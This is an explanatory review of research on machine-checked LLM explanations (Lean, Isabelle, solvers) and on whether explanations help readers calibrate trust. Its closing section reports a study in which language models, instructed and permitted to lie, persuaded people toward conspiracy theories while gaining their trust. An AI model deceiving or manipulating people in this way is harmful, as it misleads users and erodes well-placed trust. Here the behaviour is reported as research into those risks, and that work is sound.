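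The system could refuse to answer whenever the translated premises contradict each other. On ProverQA, this would raise the share of the prover's answers that are correct from 78.4% to 96.4%, but lower overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, because some of the meaningless proofs happened to give the right answer. That loss is worth accepting if the explanation matters as well as the answer.

### Rewriting an explanation until it passes

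Formal checking can also improve explanations written in ordinary language. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, start with a premise, a conclusion that should follow from it, and an explanation that connects the two. A language model analyses the grammar of each sentence and translates it into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The system then looks for three kinds of error:

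- For syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, it uses Isabelle's error messages.
- For contradictions, it asks the prover to derive "false" from the premises.
- For rules that are too general, such as "all animals are mammals", it asks the language model to compare them with what it knows of the world.

If the prover still finds no proof, the model writes an outline of one, and the prover tests each step. The model then rewrites the explanation based on the step that failed. In one case, the premise described a man and a woman on a park bench, the conclusion was that there were people outside, and the explanation was that a man and a woman were at the park. The prover could not complete the proof, because nothing stated that men and women are people or that a park is outdoors.

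The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3, the most successful of four models, on 100 cases from each collection. The system allowed up to ten rounds of rewriting.

| Collection | Passed at first | Passed after rewriting | Passed after rewriting with the earlier system | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 41% | 95% | 69% | 1.5 |
| QASC (school science) | 17% | 90% | 38% | 2.5 |
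| WorldTree (school science, longer explanations) | 7% | 73% | 31% | 3.6 |

The initial rates were low partly because ordinary explanations leave much for the reader to fill in. Other failures came from the translation, as shown by the earlier system's initial pass rates of only 25%, 4% and 3% on the same cases.

The high rates after rewriting, including the 95%, measure validity and not truth, because the system is given the conclusion and changes the explanation until the conclusion follows. A false premise can make the conclusion follow as well as a true one can, and the main safeguard relies on the language model itself to identify rules that are too general.

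### Checking the premises against a source

In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can reach the same wrong answer in two ways. It can invent a step in its written reasoning, or it can write the invention into the solver's premises and let the solver derive the answer from it. Their system therefore allows the model to propose facts from the source, but only the solver may derive intermediate results and the conclusion. The system translates each question twice and abstains if the two attempts disagree. For contracts, a language model also rechecks the facts behind each answer against the source.

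Li and colleagues tested the system with ByteDance's Seed and with DeepSeek on questions about contracts, medical calculations, and dependencies between theorems in a mathematical library. All figures are percentages, and abstentions count as errors in the last column.

| Task and model | Ordinary reasoning: correct | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
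| Contracts, Seed | 79.6 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 81.4 |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 79.9 | 79.9 | 88.7 | 70.9 |
| Medical calculations, Seed | 66.1 | 78.0 | 92.9 | 72.5 |
| Medical calculations, DeepSeek | 71.5 | 66.6 | 95.2 | 63.5 |
| Mathematical library, Seed | 50.0 | 98.5 | 93.9 | 92.5 |
| Mathematical library, DeepSeek | 51.5 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 79.0 |

The answers given were more reliable in every row, but DeepSeek abstained so often on contracts and medical calculations that it gave fewer correct answers overall. The gain was largest for the mathematical library, where the answer depends on long chains of recorded steps and misreading is unlikely.

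The comparison with the source was of limited help. On the contracts, 252 of DeepSeek's wrong answers passed the requirement that both attempts agree. Rechecking the premises against the source caught 63 of them but also held back 51 correct answers. With Seed, it caught 8 of 128 wrong answers and held back 14 correct ones. Li and colleagues warn that the model that checks the premises may misread the source in the same way as the model that wrote them. Requiring two attempts to agree has the same limitation, since both can misread a clause in the same way.

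The results on the contracts also show that the older method is far from able to handle real documents. Logic-LM got none of the questions right with either model, and LINC got 16.0% right with Seed and 0.2% with DeepSeek. Scores this low presumably mean that the systems failed to produce a usable answer in most cases.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics suits formal checking better than contracts do, because its premises are definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, which don't have to be checked against facts about a particular town or patient. Mathematicians mostly use Lean for this checking, which appeared in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the "trust bottleneck" that Lean addresses, in which no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean* that users have to trust only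 a small part of the program, and that they can export a proof and check it independently.

Language models can now write both the proof and the Lean code. AxiomProver, for example, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), human mathematicians then add an explanation for readers. In this case, the checked proof and the text that people read are therefore separate documents.

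In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, notes that this completed a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise. The model did not find a new argument but translated one, following an account published in 1995, into a form that a computer program can check.

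On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). According to the theorem, no method can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Coppola's proposal calls for this kind of proof, since anyone can check the basis for the claim without trusting the model that produced it.

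### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors.

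A proof checker would certainly catch a sign error, but the three withdrawals are weak evidence for formal checking because they all go back to one mistake. If Lean code made no difference, a single mistake would still have had about a 55% chance of being in a paper without code. The way Lean works is better evidence for formal checking, and measuring Lean's effect on this collection would require a larger number of errors.

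Lean code attached to a paper may also prove something other than the paper's main claim. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on social media, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code does not state the main theorem. For example, in a manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole result.

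Xena therefore recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and adds that in many cases, including OpenAI's collection, nobody has yet done so systematically. A program can do part of this testing by searching for two things. The first is Lean's keyword "sorry", which marks a gap that the author intends to fill later. Everything built on a lemma with such a gap is unproved. The second is the use of commands that hand part of the checking to the compiler. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that these commands increase the amount of code users have to trust. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof, which is a good reason to run important proofs through a second, independent checker.

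### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

No such search can establish that the theorem in the code is the one in the title. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If the translator leaves out "prime", the statement becomes trivial, since 10, for instance, is 9 + 1. Lean would correctly accept a proof of that statement, but it would not be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

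*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a procedure in which one copy of GPT-5 proposes a proof and another criticises it until they agree, and the model then writes the proof in Lean. A person checks that the premises and conclusion of the Lean version match those of the original theorem, and Lean checks the steps between them. If both checks succeed, the Lean proof is valid, even if the proof in ordinary language contains an invented step. Le Duc and Liberti consider it unlikely that Lean would accept a proof with invented premises, but they add that such an error would be especially hard to notice, because people stop looking for errors once they know that a proof checker has approved a proof.

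This human step is much shorter than checking a whole proof, but it still takes time and expertise. Le Duc and Liberti's system produced proofs for five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and almost a third of 66 conjectures about numbers. But they asked readers not to treat any of these proofs as correct yet, because formalisation, partly done by people, was taking much longer than expected. A year later, formalisation had become much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do "lasting damage".

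Outside mathematics, the meaning of a sentence is often less definite, and a formula can distort it without anyone noticing. *Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a logic program constructs the proofs and a language model puts them into words. One example begins with three medical rules: infections tend to raise the white blood cell count, patients with a high count often have a fever, and those with both a fever and an infection typically need antibiotics.

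A fixed template turns the four conditions in these rules into five formulas that are contradictory by design. Three of them resemble the medical rules without "tend to", "often" and "typically". The fourth is that the patient has an infection. The fifth, which has no counterpart in the original rules, is that infection, a high count, fever and a need for antibiotics never all occur together. The doctor's rules are consistent and the template created the contradiction, but the language model explains it as a tension between the treatment rule and the assumptions behind it. Although every inference is valid, the explanation would mislead anyone who took it as a comment on the rules.

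### Facts about the world and offensive language

Even after a perfect translation, someone still has to check that the premises are true, whether they concern a town charter, the dose in a medical note or the wording of a contract. Formal checking makes this easier because it can identify the premises a conclusion depends on. For example, Quan and colleagues' system drops every sentence that the finished proof does not use, so a fact-checker has fewer claims to look up.

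Canoğlu and Qara tested only first-order logic, the kind used in the example about Leo. They note that reasoning about time, necessity, exceptions and arithmetic would each need its own translator and solver. Many explanations also weigh evidence instead of giving a strict proof. A system that accepts only strict proofs would have to leave out many sound conclusions or present them as certain when they are not.

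Validity has little to do with whether a sentence is offensive. Summary E in the Harrowfield example called the council idiots. A model could support this with the premises that only idiots close swimming pools and that the council has voted to close one. The conclusion follows from these premises and is still offensive. Someone could dispute the first premise, but even a true and well-supported statement about a person's body or illness can be offensive.

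Formalising a sentence can even hide offensive wording. "I love being chubby" might become LovesBeingChubby(speaker). This formula omits whether the wording is polite or vulgar, so a polite translation and a crude one with the same literal meaning would share it. A logical check can therefore catch an insult that adds a claim, but not one that only changes the tone.

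## How explanations affect the trust of readers

The case for requiring explanations assumes that they help readers accept true output and reject false output. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, cite research suggesting that explanations might foster trust, which they define as people's willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. By that definition, a system can also gain trust by persuading people of falsehoods. Explanations make trust better placed only if they help readers tell true output from false.

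Suppose a browser adds dates to 100 news summaries, and 80 of the dates are true. Without explanations, a reader accepts 60 of the true dates and 10 of the false ones. With explanations, the same reader accepts 76 true dates and 18 false ones. The reader now trusts the browser more, but the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false dates shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5. The number of correct decisions still rises from 70 to 78, because most of the dates are true. Reporting only overall accuracy in an experiment can therefore make explanations look more useful than they are.

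### Advice on reviews and logic questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in several earlier studies explanations had improved people's decisions, but the AI would have done better still on its own. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

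Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions like those in law school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and those judging reviews got a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by always following the AI.

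Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the recommendation. For logic questions, it was a short argument prepared by one of the researchers, even when the recommended answer was wrong.

On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was better than either they or the AI did alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

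One exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because the program told them after every review whether they had been right.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI's confidence was high and for two competing answers when it was low. Participants then followed the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A reader who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer.

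On the logic questions, 63% of participants who saw adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. It is unclear how much showing the AI's confidence helped, because no participant saw a recommendation without it.

### Checking claims with ChatGPT or Wikipedia

Highlighted words are a limited kind of explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that chatbots write as fluent paragraphs. In the study, 80 online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers, and half of them were false.

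One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program, about 1,900 words in total. A third saw a short explanation judging whether the claim was true, written by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, from the same passages. The remaining groups saw either both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

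ChatGPT's single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of human judgements that were correct when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
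| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Overall, participants were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, and they spent one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many wrote that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject.

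Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong explanations, and participants took slightly longer than with the passages alone. Arguments for both sides reduced the harm, but they made participants less accurate when ChatGPT's single verdict would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated "third", while its argument against gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from the two arguments which number is right.

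If the percentages in the table stayed the same, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than passages whenever more than about 70% of the explanations were right. With a system that was right 95% of the time, readers would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept about two thirds of the wrong explanations, and they would do better overall by accepting every explanation. This was already true in the experiment, where ChatGPT was right 78% of the time and readers were right 74% of the time.

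The most common reason participants rejected a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim stated, in deliberately odd language, that the politician Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York, a contradiction that readers could notice without knowing anything about Hughes.

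### Links to sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them believed its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, though such explanations often are not. Participants also looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, so the researchers tested the effects of sources and contradictions in a larger experiment.

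They recruited 308 American adults online and gave each of them eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question. Participants did not know that half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The explanations and links came from ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

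The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. The average indicates how much they relied on Theta, and the difference indicates how well placed that reliance was.

| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | −11.0 |
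| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | +3.0 |

The first difference is negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so participants' trust was better placed, though they did not trust Theta more overall.

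Even with sources alone, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, participants who opened at least one link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect that more careful people opened links. The links were all real and relevant. A link to a page that doesn't support the answer could make a false answer look better documented than it is.

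Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, against 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, however, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that a program could find such contradictions and highlight them for the reader.

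However, a contradiction can help readers spot an error only if the model contradicts itself. The invented explanation for the Canal Street pool, in which a charter of 1191 leads to an opening date of 1991, is consistent. If the explanation linked to the town's records, a reader who opened the link would see that the year was wrong.

### Fluent and friendly chatbots

An explanation gives readers reasons, but it also gives them more fluent text, which may itself affect their trust. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. The eloquence apparently made up for the errors. Such ratings measure how credible a chatbot seems, and people might still check an answer before acting on it.

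A conversational manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), from Penn State University, describes experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less users applied their usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition and judgement, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying answers helped make users more sceptical.

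Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) are less optimistic about such tools in *The Decision to Verify*. People in their study kept relying on a chatbot's answers even though they had fact-checking tools, and a warm tone made them agree with incorrect answers more often. Some participants always checked and others never did, much as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where 45 people opened links every time they could. A tool can therefore work well for those who use it but leave many readers unprotected. Participants who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though this may again be because they were more careful.

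*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that people can trust AI more without having better reason to. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the theory found the model more informative and reported greater trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. A company that used these ratings to choose between the two versions would have chosen the one that misled people.

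Later corrections undid the increase in belief. More of the large changes in belief came from arguments against conspiracy theories than from arguments for them. But these models were following instructions to persuade, whereas ordinary hallucinations are not attempts at persuasion. The MIT Media Lab studied a related risk by giving nearly 600 people accurate or deceptive AI feedback on news headlines, with or without explanations. It warns that systems capable of strong reasoning could amplify misinformation.

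### Paid participants and professional readers

Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that explanations caused the changes in the controlled experiments. It is less clear how large those changes would be in a hospital or newsroom. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study finished within about 15 minutes, earned $3.75, and had little reason to care whether their answers were right. The same researchers' participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time when someone was watching them think aloud, compared with 25.8% online, so the setting evidently matters a great deal.

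The questions also prevented people from using what they knew. Si and colleagues chose claims designed to deceive, and Kim and colleagues dropped any question that at least half of a test group could answer. A doctor reading a note about a familiar patient can better judge whether it is right, as can an editor reading about a town they know. Professionals can also look beyond the links on the screen, and they may lose their jobs over a serious mistake.

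There are also reasons to expect professionals to do worse. Theta was wrong half the time and ChatGPT 22% of the time, but a professional may see no errors for weeks and gradually stop checking. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned immediately when they had made a mistake, whereas an editor may never hear about a wrong date. Professional training and a great deal to lose did not stop the New York lawyers from filing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

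The models in the three main experiments date from 2024 or earlier. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will face fewer errors but lose one of the few warning signs that they noticed without help. A proof checker's approval could make false premises even harder to notice. None of the three experiments gave readers machine-checked explanations. A useful test would be to give professionals such explanations in their ordinary work, include a few false premises, and count how many of those premises they catch.
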